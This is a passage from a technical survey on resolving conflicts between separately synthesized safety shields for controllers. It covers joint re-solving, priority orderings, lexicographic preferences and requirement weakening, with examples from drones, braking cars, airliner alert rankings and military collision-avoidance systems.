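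The paper also tests actuator faults, which amount to an additional safety property that forbids certain edges. In over 200 games, the researchers made randomly chosen edges unavailable and checked the existing templates for conflicts. Most games had no conflict even when 30% of the edges were faulty, and the conflicts in the rest affected few states. Random faults are a mild test, though, because the requirements for a real machine can conflict systematically, as the terrain and traffic shields do in the squeeze.

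*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to games in which both players move at the same time, as when a gust of wind hits a drone while it is choosing its action. For safety alone, the same backward computation finds the winning region. For other requirements, the agent may need to choose at random. In the paper's example, a robot has to get into a green area without another robot, which can follow it if it moves in a predictable direction. The templates therefore put conditions on probabilities.

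If two of these templates combine without conflict, the joint winning region is the whole intersection of the separate ones. The method has no way to repair a conflict. The researchers measured how often conflicts occur by adding random requirements to four games. When a game already had one requirement to visit certain states again and again, and they added another of the same type, at most 36% of the samples had a conflict. Conflicts were more frequent when they added several requirements, or when the requirements were to stay within certain states from some point on.

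### When the initial state is deleted

If the algorithm deletes the system's initial state, no shield or other controller can guarantee all the properties, however much memory or training it has. The environment has a strategy that forces a violation of at least one property, although the agent's choices may determine which one. For example, if the drone's mission began in the valley, the drone could choose which crash to risk but could not rule out both.

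This result is called joint unrealizability. It depends on the model, the properties, the actions and the initial state, so a change to any of them can reverse it. For example, the drone could start outside the valley or gain the ability to hover. In the 7-litre tank, the algorithm deletes every state, but an 8-litre tank has a joint shield. At 1 litre, the controller can open the valve, because three seconds of inflow raise the level to at most 7. At 6 litres or more, it can close the valve, because three seconds of outflow leave at least 3. If the machine, the model and the starting point are all fixed, the designers have to weaken or give up a property.

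When there are many properties, the designers first need to find out which ones are incompatible. They can leave out one property at a time and run the algorithm again, restoring the property only if the initial state survives without it. After one run per property, the remaining properties form a group that cannot be enforced together, but dropping any one of them makes the rest enforceable. There may be other such groups, so the designers have to run the algorithm again after fixing this one.

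### Does this defeat the purpose of separate synthesis?

Engineers build shields separately to avoid solving a joint game, so solving one afterwards may seem pointless. The strength of this objection depends on why they separated the shields.

If the shields come from different suppliers, the integrator can leave them unchanged and add the joint shield as another filter, because each separate shield allows every action that the joint shield allows. The suppliers' safety proofs remain valid, and the integrator only has to show that the extra filter always allows at least one action.

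The suppliers can also carry out the repair themselves without revealing their properties to each other. The integrator compares their lists of allowed actions and reports the conflict states. Each supplier marks these states as bad, solves its own game again and returns a new shield. They repeat this until no conflict is left. The drone needs one round, because each team's shield forbids the valley once both teams treat the squeeze as bad. The car needs more rounds. In the trap at 5 metres and speed 6, for example, the position team can still choose a speed below 4 after the first report, and the comfort team can still choose a speed above 4. Neither team therefore deletes the state, but they no longer have an action in common, so the integrator has to report the state in the next round. With a top speed of 40, the exchange takes 19 rounds.

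This works only if each supplier's model can represent the states in the report. If the terrain model does not include other aircraft, it cannot distinguish the squeeze from ordinary low flight. The terrain team must then either forbid all low flight, which is safe but far too strict, or add the aircraft to its model, which brings back some of the work that separate synthesis avoided.

*Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) describes a negotiation between two agents, each with its own actions, that also keeps their requirements private. In the paper's example, two factory robots collect material from the same cell. The first robot cannot do its job if the second stays there forever, so its template includes a request that the second robot keep leaving the cell. The second robot's template has to respect this request and may contain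 requests of its own. The negotiation always ends, and it finds a solution whenever one exists. Each robot can then choose any strategy that follows its own template, whatever the other chooses. However, both robots need the same game graph, so the model is not private.

If the shields are separate because nobody knows in advance which requirements will apply, the software can re-solve the game for just the combinations that come up. Corsi and colleagues define a dynamic shield as a function that returns a minimally interfering shield for every combination of requirements from a given set. The plain intersection does not meet this definition if a combination has conflict or trap states, so the software also has to delete those. A robot may discover an obstacle when it is already in a trap for the new combination, and re-solving then detects the trap too late to avoid it.

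The objection is strongest if the joint game is too large to solve, as it was for the car platoon. An engineer can sometimes avoid this by combining only the shields that conflict. If a rover's fuel and obstacle shields conflict but its temperature shield is compatible with both, a joint game for fuel and obstacles may be enough. But the new shield is stricter than the two it replaces, so the engineer has to recheck it against the temperature shield. If the joint game is too large to solve even for the smallest group of conflicting shields, the conflict states remain, and the engineer needs a rule for what the system does when it reaches one.

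## Priority ordering

The simplest rule for a conflict state is to rank the shields in advance and obey the more important ones. Number the shields from 1, the most important, to $n$. In state $s$, the software starts with the actions that the top shield allows, $B_1 = \sigma_1(s)$, and then goes down the ranking:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap \sigma_i(s) & \text{if this set is non-empty} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

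The agent may choose any action in $B_n$. If a shield allows none of the actions remaining when its turn comes, the software ignores that shield for the step. The rule needs at most $n-1$ intersections per step and does not require solving a new game.

### What the rule guarantees

As long as the play is in $W_1$, the top shield allows at least one action and lower-ranked shields cannot empty the set, so the software always has an action to offer. Every action in $B_n$ also belongs to $\sigma_1(s)$, so all its outcomes lie in $W_1$. An agent that starts in $W_1$ therefore satisfies the top property forever, whatever the other shields allow.

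If all the shields allow some action in common, every intersection contains that action. The software then overrules no shield, and $B_n$ is the intersection of all their allowed sets, so the ranking has no effect until the first conflict.

The second property is guaranteed only until its shield first conflicts with the top one. The software can overrule a shield ranked third or lower even if that shield is compatible with each higher one individually. For example, any two of the drone's terrain, traffic and airspace shields have one allowed action in common, but all three have none. If they are ranked in that order, the terrain and traffic shields together allow only the turn, so the software overrules the airspace shield. If the designers swap the last two shields, the drone climbs and the software overrules the traffic shield.

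The rule is greedy because it obeys each shield in turn if it can, even when this means overruling more shields lower in the order. Suppose shield 1 allows $a$ and $b$, shield 2 allows only $a$, and three more shields allow only $b$. The software chooses $a$, overruling three shields to satisfy shield 2. Designers who would rather satisfy the three need a different rule, such as one that gives each shield a weight.

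### After a shield loses

When the software overrules a maximally permissive shield, every remaining action could lead outside that shield's winning region. If the chosen action does, the shield's behavior is undefined in the resulting state. The post-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, can only substitute an action that leads to a state in the winning region, and outside that region there may be no such action.

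The programmer then has to decide what to do. The easiest solution is to treat the missing answer as an empty set, so that the software ignores the shield until the play returns to its winning region. It may well return, because the environment doesn't always choose the worst outcome. In the meantime, the property has no influence, even if it hasn't been violated yet. The software would treat an action that is certain to cause a violation as equal to one that would cause it only in a rare gust of wind.

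The damage depends on whether a violation is permanent. At 8 metres from the wall and speed 12, where the distance-seeking agent ends up, the position shield requires a next speed of at most 7 and the comfort shield requires at least 10. If the position shield has priority, the car brakes too hard, but it stops before the wall and the comfort shield can then take effect again. The car hits the wall at a speed of 10 or more if the comfort shield has priority. This suggests ranking the prevention of permanent harms above that of temporary ones. That rule does not help with the drone, because both of its crashes are permanent.

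### Choices that the ranking leaves open

Like plain intersection, the greedy rule needs each shield's full list of allowed actions, and the result can serve as a pre-shield or a post-shield. Designers must decide how soon an overruled shield regains its influence. Under the rule above, it does so as soon as there is a common action again, so commands could flip back and forth at every step near the edge of a conflict. A delay prevents this, but during the delay the software ignores a shield that it could have obeyed.

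If the ranking depends on the state, for example with terrain first near the ground and traffic first higher up, neither property has a permanent guarantee because neither shield is on top everywhere. The traffic shield could command a descent that takes the drone out of the terrain shield's winning region before the ranking switches. Changing the order of the lower shields does not affect the guarantee for the top property.

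Finally, an error in the model can cause the play to leave the top shield's winning region. If the software starts with the set of all actions instead of $\sigma_1(s)$ and ignores any shield that offers no actions, it can continue with the highest-priority shield that does. The system then keeps running, but the top property is no longer guaranteed.

### The drone still enters the valley

Suppose the drone's designers rank terrain first. At the start, both shields allow the valley and the detour, so the software does too. In the squeeze, the terrain shield allows only a climb, so the drone climbs into the other aircraft. If the squeeze occurs on 10% of trips through the valley, an agent that prefers the valley because it is shorter hits traffic on one trip in ten. The detour would have satisfied both properties on every trip. If the designers rank traffic first, the drone hits the ground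 equally often.

The same is true of any set of shields. Until the first conflict, the ranking allows exactly the actions that plain intersection allows, so it cannot keep the system out of a trap. (A ranking of whole strategies, which the next section describes, would choose the detour.)

Ranking the shields can also make conflicts between them harder to notice. Software without a ranking may halt when its shields conflict, which alerts the engineers, but a ranking lets it keep running. Engineers who use a ranking should therefore log every step at which it overrules a shield.

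The agent may learn to take the detour if the penalty for crashing is large enough. If the valley earns 1 point more than the detour, the penalty must exceed 10 points before the detour gives a higher reward on average. Whether the agent satisfies the second property then depends on how the designers set the reward, and the shield was supposed to remove that dependence.

### Alert rankings in airliners

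The best-documented rankings of this kind are in aviation. An airliner has separate warnings for stalls, windshear (a sudden change in the wind), terrain and other aircraft. The traffic system, known as TCAS or ACAS, issues "resolution advisories", which tell the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. According to the US aviation regulator's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (FAA, 2024), a stall warning, a windshear warning or a "Pull Up" alert from the terrain system takes precedence over a resolution advisory, which takes precedence over instructions from air traffic control.

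The European regulator, EASA, publishes a more detailed ranking of alerts for certifying terrain warning systems. It has 23 numbered alerts, starting with a windshear warning and a "Pull Up" warning for a high sink rate. Traffic alerts come last and have no number. A plausible reason for putting terrain above traffic is that the other aircraft may still get out of the way.

The equipment enforces part of the ranking itself. When a stall, windshear or "Pull Up" warning sounds, the traffic system stops issuing resolution advisories until 10 seconds after the warning ends. This is cruder than the greedy rule, which would still let the traffic system choose among the manoeuvres that avoid the ground. According to the FAA guidance, the traffic system also loses some functions at low altitude.

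| Height above ground | What the traffic system no longer issues |
|---|---|
| Below 1,450 feet | Advisories to descend faster |
| Below 1,100 feet | Advisories to descend |
| Below 1,000 feet | Any resolution advisories |
| Below 500 feet | Spoken alerts about nearby traffic |

Each limit has a margin of 100 feet either way so that the system does not switch rapidly on and off. The limits prevent many conflicts by removing the commands that the terrain system would be most likely to oppose. But they also leave an aircraft at 900 feet without a resolution advisory, even if it could avoid a collision by climbing.

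Pilots usually carry out these commands, so the ranking lacks the guarantees of the greedy rule. *Use of the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* (2024), a safety advisory from RASG-PA, a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, explains that TCAS II is connected to the autopilot only on suitably equipped Airbus aircraft. It cites an estimate by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, that crews fly 40 to 50% of resolution advisories wrongly. Some pilots ignore an advisory because they are close to the ground, and others because they give priority to the controller's instruction.

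The second of these reasons reverses the official ranking, which is especially dangerous when two aircraft are involved. According to the FAA guidance, midair collisions have occurred when one crew followed its advisory and the other followed air traffic control. The traffic systems on the two aircraft coordinate their advisories, so each crew's manoeuvre is safe only if the other crew uses the same ranking.

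### Automatic collision avoidance in fighter jets

Some military systems are closer to shields because they take control of the aircraft. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot in May 2016. He had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds before the system recovered it.

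The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) does the same for collisions between aircraft. The jets exchange their predicted paths over a data link and agree on a combination of escape manoeuvres. Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*, rank the system's requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. Preventing collisions comes last because, they argue, pilots would reject a system that gave full protection but disturbed their normal flying, so partial protection that pilots accept is better.

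Either system could cause the accident that the other is meant to prevent. Air Force Magazine reports that Auto GCAS's pull-up could lead to a midair collision, and that developers were changing Auto ACAS so that it would not steer a jet into the ground. To avoid disturbing the pilot, both systems also wait until the last moment, so each may have few safe manoeuvres left if both activate at once. Auto ACAS can choose among nine manoeuvres, while Auto GCAS's standard recovery is always the same.

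The Air Force Research Laboratory combined the two systems in the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS). Its programme manager, Amy Burns, told the defence news site Warrior Maven that her team was studying situations in which both systems try to activate at the same time. According to Air Force Magazine, the integration required "prioritizing potentially conflicting commands" and making each system account for the other's hazard. The second measure reduces the number of conflicts by changing which manoeuvres each system treats as safe, rather than ranking the commands.

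A test flight put the combined system in much the same position as the drone in the valley. Norris, who was a passenger on the flight, describes it in *Inside View*. Two F-16s flew towards each other through a gap between two mountains. For safety they were 1,200 feet apart in altitude, but the system treated them as level. Both jets banked right and climbed, avoiding the mountains and each other. The test pilot explained that they had tried to make the system choose between the two hazards, and that "the smart decision is that it will avoid both". The system could do so because a single manoeuvre was safe for both hazards. The public accounts do not give the rule for cases where no such manoeuvre exists.

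Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019, and by July 2020 it had saved 11 pilots, according to Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. Auto ICAS completed a successful flight test programme in 2017, but it lacked a fast, encrypted data link suitable for operational use. There was apparently little pressure to solve this. In Norris's *Next Steps For Auto-Integrated Collision Avoidance On F-16*, a manager at Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, said there was "no official requirement" for it. In September 2024, Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* still described Auto ICAS as something the team had developed and did not mention it entering service.

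Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided ranking altogether in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* by merging several flight limits into a single safety function for a modified F-16.

### The winner-takes-all criticism

Software engineers use the term "feature interaction" for unexpected behaviour that arises when independently developed components work together. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the usual solutions as "winner-takes-all", because they obey one component and discard the others. If several components protect something important, any choice of winner can be harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a drone is carrying a donated organ to a hospital when turbulence drains its battery. One component tells it to fly on and another to land. If landing has priority, the drone is safe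 but the organ may expire, and a patient may die.

They tested this in simulations of the organ drone and of a surveillance drone that has to stay inside a boundary and away from a pursuer. For each drone, they generated 25 random scenarios and ran ranking with each component on top in turn. They measured how far the drone exceeded or fell short of each requirement. Ranking did best on the top-ranked component's requirement, but averaged over both requirements it did worse than their own method, which relaxes the requirements until they are compatible. The average lets a large success on one requirement offset a failure on the other, which is questionable if both are about safety. When their method cannot relax the requirements enough, it also picks one of the conflicting actions.

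Part of the criticism does not apply to the greedy rule, which overrules a shield only if the shields' lists of actions have no action in common. In these simulations, each component proposes a single action, and the software counts two components as conflicting if both try to control the same thing, such as the drone's direction.

In a real conflict, however, the lower-ranked shield has no influence, so its requirement can be violated more severely than necessary. In the braking example, when the car is 8 metres from the wall at speed 12 and the position shield ranks first, the car may brake by anything from 5 to 12. The distance-seeking agent brakes by only 5, which leaves it 1 metre from the wall at speed 7, so it then has to brake by 7. If it had braked by 6 at first, it would never have had to brake harder than that. Both choices violate the comfort limit of 2, but braking by 6 first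 is gentler, and a ranking of shields cannot express this.

The usual argument for a fixed priority order is that it is predictable and therefore easier to certify. Regulators already expect conflicts between systems to have a defined outcome. The requirements for a ground collision system in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) include rules that prevent contradictory commands to the flight controls and give the pilot precedence. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) identifies the standard ASTM F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for safety mechanisms that monitor a controller and intervene.

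Such a mechanism is simpler to certify than the controller behind it, and, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the controller. A ranking has a similar advantage. The proof for the top property uses only the top shield and the greedy rule, so a supplier can replace any lower shield without affecting that proof. More generally, whether the software overrules a shield in a given state depends only on that shield and the ones above it.

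The advantage does not extend to lower-priority shields. Suppose the drone has only the terrain and airspace shields, which agree on a climb. If the designers insert the traffic shield between them, the drone has to turn instead, and the traffic shield overrides the airspace shield in a state where the airspace shield used to take effect. Although the airspace shield has not changed, its supplier has to recheck the states in which it still takes effect.

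## Lexicographic preferences and weakened requirements

A priority ordering lets the drone fly into the valley because it applies only once the shields conflict. A lexicographic preference ranks whole strategies, so it accounts for where an action can lead. For a given starting state, each strategy has a list $(g_1, \dots, g_n)$, in which $g_i$ is 1 if the strategy keeps property $i$ whatever the environment does, and 0 otherwise. Two lists are compared like words in a dictionary, by the first place where they differ, and the list with a 1 there is better. The best strategy therefore keeps the top property if any strategy can, keeps the second if that is possible without giving up the top one, and so on.

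With terrain ranked first, a drone that enters the valley and climbs in the squeeze has the list (1, 0), because it never hits the ground but may hit another aircraft. A drone that takes the detour has (1, 1), so the lexicographic preference rules out entering the valley at the start.

### Solving for one property at a time

An engineer can find the best strategies by solving for the top property, restricting the game to the resulting shield, solving for the next property inside the restricted game, and so on. Let $G_0$ be the full game, $s_0$ the starting state, and $V_i$ the winning region for property $i$ when the agent may use only the actions left in $G_{i-1}$. Then

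$$G_i = \begin{cases} G_{i-1} \text{ restricted to } V_i & \text{if } s_0 \in V_i \\ G_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To restrict a game to $V_i$, the algorithm removes every state outside it and every action that could lead outside it. The formula has the same form as the greedy rule's, but the algorithm drops a property only if no strategy from $s_0$ can satisfy it together with the properties already accepted, whereas the greedy rule ignores a shield whenever the current state has no common action left.

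Once the algorithm has accepted some properties, the actions left in the game are exactly those of the joint shield for these properties, by the same argument as for the re-solved joint game. Every strategy that satisfies the accepted properties uses only these actions, so the algorithm can also accept the next property if and only if $s_0$ remains in the game after the next computation.

If $s_0$ lies in the joint winning region, the algorithm accepts every property and returns the joint shield, however the properties are ranked. The ranking matters only for other starting states. For example, two teams that disagree about whether terrain or traffic should rank first will still get the same shield for a drone that starts outside the valley.

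Solving the traffic game inside the terrain shield removes the squeeze and then the valley, as re-solving the joint game does, and leaves the drone only the detour. If the drone still ends up in the squeeze, perhaps because the model was wrong, the engineer's software can run the algorithm with the squeeze as $s_0$. The algorithm then drops the traffic property, keeps the terrain shield and returns a climb. A priority ordering gives the same answer in the squeeze, but a drone that starts outside the valley never needs it.

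Rerunning the algorithm in every new state can lose guarantees when there are three or more properties. Suppose the software has dropped property 2 and is keeping properties 1 and 3. If the environment then makes a harmless move, property 2 may become possible again, but only if the software drops property 3. A fresh run would switch to property 2 and lose property 3, which the original strategy had guaranteed.

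The algorithm solves only $n$ games, but each game after the first must include the states of all the properties accepted so far. In the worst case, the algorithm has to solve the full joint game, so a lexicographic preference does not help with a system like the ten-car platoon, whose joint game is too large to solve.

Some tools combine the two approaches. DCSYNTH (Wakankar, Pandya and Matteplackel, 2017) takes hard requirements, which the controller must always meet, and a ranked list of soft ones. It uses the full backward computation only for the hard requirements, to find their maximally permissive controller. Then, at each step, it greedily picks the output that satisfies the best set of soft requirements in lexicographic order. Wakankar and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy choice is not globally optimal.

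### One property kept at the price of two

Suppose the detour crosses restricted airspace and the only other route is a gorge. Once in the gorge, the drone can only continue, and depending on the environment it may get through safely, be blown into the rock or meet another aircraft in its path. The designers rank airspace first, then terrain, then traffic. If 1 marks a property that is guaranteed and 0 one that is not, the gorge has the list (1, 0, 0) and the detour has (0, 1, 1), so the drone flies into the gorge. It would do the same if the gorge endangered ten lower-ranked properties instead of two.

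The algorithm correctly applied the designers' ranking, which put avoiding restricted airspace first. If they put it last, the drone takes the detour. But a ranking that looks reasonable for each pair of properties can still be wrong for groups of properties. For example, someone may think that avoiding restricted airspace matters more than either a small risk to the drone or a small risk to other traffic, but not more than both risks together, and a strict ranking cannot express that preference.

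The lists of ones and zeros also fail to distinguish a gorge where one trip in a million ends badly from one where every trip does. Once the algorithm has dropped a property, it does nothing to make a violation less likely.

### Probabilities

*Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) defines the preference for two-player games that also involve chance. The list then contains the probability of meeting each objective against the worst possible opponent. Each objective is either to avoid a set of states forever or to reach such a set eventually. The basic algorithm solves for the top objective, removes every action that is not optimal for it and moves on to the next.

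If all the objectives are about safety and violations are permanent, as with the drone's two crashes, any strategy that uses only the remaining actions is optimal. This is no longer true if reaching a target ranks above a safety property. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent's first priority is to reach a target and its second is to avoid a dangerous set. The agent can circle safely between two states forever and never reach the target, even though no single step is a mistake, because each one leaves its chance of reaching the target unchanged. They fix this by requiring the agent to eventually reach either the target or a state from which the target can't be reached.

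When the ranking compares probabilities of violation, the drone does have a reason to make violations of a dropped property less likely. But the smallest difference in the top-ranked property outweighs any difference in the properties below it. Suppose the detour leads to a terrain collision on 10 trips in a million and never to a traffic collision, while the valley leads to a terrain collision on 9 trips in a million and a traffic collision on 100,000 in a million. If avoiding terrain ranks first, the drone takes the valley. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities to within one in a million, so in practice the choice would depend on errors in the model.

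In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) ask when lexicographic preferences are reasonable. The standard theory of rational choice derives a single utility number from four axioms. One of them, Continuity, requires that if $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, some gamble between $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$. Hausner showed in 1954 that without this axiom, utilities become lists of numbers compared lexicographically.

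Shakerinava and colleagues replace Continuity for one unsafe outcome $o^\dagger$ with an axiom they call Safety First. For all gambles $p$ and $q$ without unsafe outcomes, and for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \;\prec\; q$$

Under a lexicographic preference for safety, any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe one. An agent with this preference provably compares strategies by their probability of safety and uses expected reward only to break ties. No single reward function represents this preference in general. A crash penalty of just over 10 points keeps the drone out of the valley if the squeeze occurs on 10% of trips, but at 0.1% the penalty must exceed 1,000, and no fixed penalty is large enough for every probability.

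They also prove that a lexicographic agent has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, needs no random choices and is best from every starting state. An agent that maximizes reward under a limit on expected cost may have no such policy. The proof assumes that every entry in the list discounts later outcomes, so the theorem does not directly cover an undiscounted probability of staying safe forever. They concede that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that nobody is willing to trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon. Their Safety First result treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, so it separates safety from reward, but the designers need the general version with longer lists to rank terrain above traffic.

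### Measuring how far a requirement is missed

Once a system violates a safety property, the property remains violated. The strategies of Chatterjee and colleagues therefore keep track of which objectives the agent has already met or violated, and ignore those from then on. In the braking car example, one hard stop violates the comfort limit, so the limit no longer applies and the car may brake with any force.

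Minimum-violation planning avoids this by scoring how badly a plan breaks each requirement. An early paper, *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), describes how to find a path that satisfies the most important parts of a specification when no path satisfies all of it. Graded scores let the planner compare two plans that break the same requirement. For example, if the score is the hardest braking in the plan, the car 8 metres from the wall at speed 12 brakes by 6 at first and never by more. A ranking of shields could not ensure this.

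*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to cars. Signal temporal logic is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, and it measures how comfortably a plan meets each requirement or how far it falls short. In the paper's running example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The planner ranks avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The best plan swerves around the vehicle and returns to the lane, with penalties of (0, 1, 1) in that order. A plan that stays in the lane but makes little progress has penalties of (0, 5, 0), and a plan that hits something has penalties of (1, 4, 0).

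The usual way to compute such a plan is to solve one optimization problem per requirement, holding each cost at its minimum while solving for the next. Each added requirement makes this slower. The method also has the same oversensitivity as the probabilities above. In an example from the paper, a plan with costs (3.005, 100) is preferred to one with costs (3.006, 2).

Halder and colleagues deal with this by sorting the costs into intervals. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might then count as the same violation, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would count as a more serious one. The intervals also allow the whole list of costs to be encoded as one number, with the top requirement in the leading digits, so that an ordinary solver can minimize it. The paper shows that the planner may now choose a plan that is slightly worse on the top requirement. Someone also has to choose the boundaries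 between intervals, and two nearly identical costs can still fall into different ones.

These planners predict a single future for each plan, whereas a safety game accounts for every outcome in $T(s,a)$. A planner that predicts no traffic in the valley will send the drone through it, even if traffic is possible. Halder and colleagues recommend that the car carry out a plan that deliberately breaks a requirement only after a safety operator or an automatic check approves it.

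### Relaxing barrier functions in order

Control barrier functions give a natural measure of violation, namely how far the chosen input falls short of a constraint. Lee, Kim and Ames (2023), in *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, use it to rank conflicting barriers for walking robots. The top barrier remains a hard constraint. In their simpler method, Relaxed-CBF-QP, the program may miss the second constraint by an amount $\delta \ge 0$, and it minimizes

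$$\lambda_u \|u^* - u\|^2 + \lambda_\delta\, \delta^2$$

where $u^*$ is the controller's proposed input and the two weights $\lambda$ set the balance between following the controller and satisfying the second barrier. The other method, Hierarchical-CBF-QP, works in two stages. It first computes the input $\hat u_2$ that it would choose if the second barrier were the only one. It then solves a program like the one above, in which $\delta$ is the difference between the rate at which $\hat u_2$ would change the second barrier function and the rate that the actual input achieves.

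The weights strongly affect the result even in the simplest case. For the cart on the rail, the obstacle ahead requires $u \le 1$ and the other cart behind requires $u \ge 2$. Suppose the obstacle constraint ranks first and the controller proposes a speed of 0. The shortfall on the second constraint is $2 - u$, so both methods minimize $u^2 + \rho\,(2-u)^2$ with $\rho = \lambda_\delta/\lambda_u$. The solution is $u = 2\rho/(1+\rho)$, capped at 1. With $\rho = 1$ the cart moves at the maximum permitted speed, but with $\rho = 0.25$ it moves at only 0.4, even though it could go faster and reduce the shortfall without violating the first constraint. A true lexicographic method would minimize the shortfall first and only then the deviation from the proposed speed.

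With three or more barriers, one program can contain all the shortfalls, each with its own weight. Lee and colleagues found this version too sensitive to the weights, because badly chosen ones can improve a less important constraint at the expense of a more important one. They propose a cascade that solves one program per barrier, from most to least important, and fixes the value of each shortfall before moving to the next.

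In a test of the two-level methods, a four-legged A1 robot had to walk past two danger zones. Heavy boxes marked the more important zone, and artificial turf with a light box in the middle marked the other. The robot hit the light box but still reached its goal under Relaxed-CBF-QP, and it walked around the box under Hierarchical-CBF-QP. In simulation, a higher weight on the less important zone kept the robot further out of that zone but also further from its planned path, and with too high a weight the robot had trouble returning to the path.

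The hierarchy may not explain the difference between the two walks. If the proposed input breaks the second constraint and some available input satisfies it, $\hat u_2$ satisfies it exactly, and both methods penalize the same shortfall. With equal weights, they would choose the same input in a conflict, as they do for the cart. The researchers tuned the hierarchical method's weights by simulating many random samples, and this tuning probably accounts for much of its advantage. Both methods decide from moment to moment, so they handle a conflict more gently than the greedy rule but do not steer the robot away from one.

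### Choosing which constraints to drop

Allowing small shortfalls everywhere can leave every constraint broken. Suppose a controller has to satisfy $u \le 0$, $u \le 1$ and $u \ge 5$. The input that minimizes the sum of the squared shortfalls is $u = 2$, which breaks all three. If the controller dropped $u \ge 5$, it could satisfy the other two.

In *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers*, Rousseas, Lee and colleagues (2025) criticize relaxation for mixing up how many constraints to enforce with how far to satisfy each one. They divide the constraints into hard ones, which the controller always enforces, and soft ones, which it enforces completely or not at all. Finding the largest set of constraints that can hold together is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and they develop faster selection methods. These methods use a feasibility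 test equivalent to the one by Cohen and colleagues. The test has to hold for all non-negative weights, but Rousseas and colleagues prove that checking a finite list of weight combinations is enough. In simulations, their methods performed about as well as existing ones and took less computation.

Satisfying as many constraints as possible is close to the opposite of a lexicographic preference. In the gorge example, it would send the drone through restricted airspace, because that breaks one requirement instead of endangering two. This makes sense when the soft constraints matter about equally. But the method can't resolve some conflicts between safety shields, because it assumes that hard constraints never conflict, and designers are supposed to class critical safety requirements as hard. If avoiding terrain and avoiding traffic are both hard constraints, the method can't drop either one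 when they conflict.

### Loosening a requirement by degrees

Ranking requirements can leave the lowest-ranked ones with no guarantee, even when modestly weaker requirements could all be met. Wakankar and colleagues give the example of a bus arbiter, a circuit that lets one of six devices use a shared connection in each cycle. No arbiter can guarantee every device an answer within two cycles. When the researchers ranked the two-cycle limits as soft requirements, the top device waited at most two cycles and the next at most three, but the other four could wait forever. DCSYNTH can also build an arbiter that answers every device within six cycles.

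Requirement weakening looks for such concessions. It works only if a weaker version of a requirement is still worth enforcing. If the drone's shields forbid only contact with the ground or the other aircraft, any weaker version would permit a collision. In practice, shields usually enforce a distance, which can be reduced. Suppose the other aircraft is 200 metres above the ground, the terrain shield requires 150 metres of clearance and the traffic shield requires 100. The requirements conflict, but a drone that accepts 120 and 80 metres can pass between the aircraft and the ground.

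The method by Chu and colleagues automates this search. For each requirement, the designers state the original version and the weakest version they would accept. The weaker version can loosen a threshold, such as a minimum altitude of 5 metres that may drop to 2, or a time window, so that a condition has to hold for a shorter period or an event may happen later. When two components conflict, the software uses a model to predict the drone's next few states and searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies both requirements with the smallest total loosening. This problem is a mixed-integer linear program (an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers), which standard solvers can handle.

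The total adds up how much each requirement is loosened, so in general the choice of units implicitly weights the requirements. A percentage point of battery charge would count as much as a metre of distance. The two case studies happen to avoid this problem. For the organ-delivery drone, the designers kept the delivery time fixed and allowed only the battery level at which the drone must land to drop, from 40% to 20%. For the surveillance drone, both requirements are distances. It should stay more than 10 metres from its pursuer and, when it comes too close to the boundary, return to more than 20 metres from it. Both distances can be loosened to a minimum of 2 metres.

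The tests ran on PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, with a simulated drone. With weakening, the organ drone met its minimum landing requirement even in the worst run, but not under a priority ordering. No method could guarantee the delivery time. The surveillance drone sometimes reached a position from which it could not avoid crossing the boundary, and then no permitted weakening helped. Its worst violation of the boundary requirement scored $-22.26$, compared with $-46.26$ under a priority ordering. Chu and colleagues had expected weakening to give a stronger guarantee of the minimum requirements, but they report that the results do not support this.

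The solver took 0.28 seconds on average, which fits within the autopilot's half-second control cycle, but the slowest case could still exceed it. The paper advises against the method for functions such as emergency braking, where even a small loss of performance is unacceptable, and recommends a priority ordering for them instead.

### Repairing a specification while the system runs

Two shields may also be compatible only because their designers assumed that some situation never occurs. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) studies a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water rises too high, and it must be off after methane appears, because running it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two requirements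 leave the pump with no allowed action.

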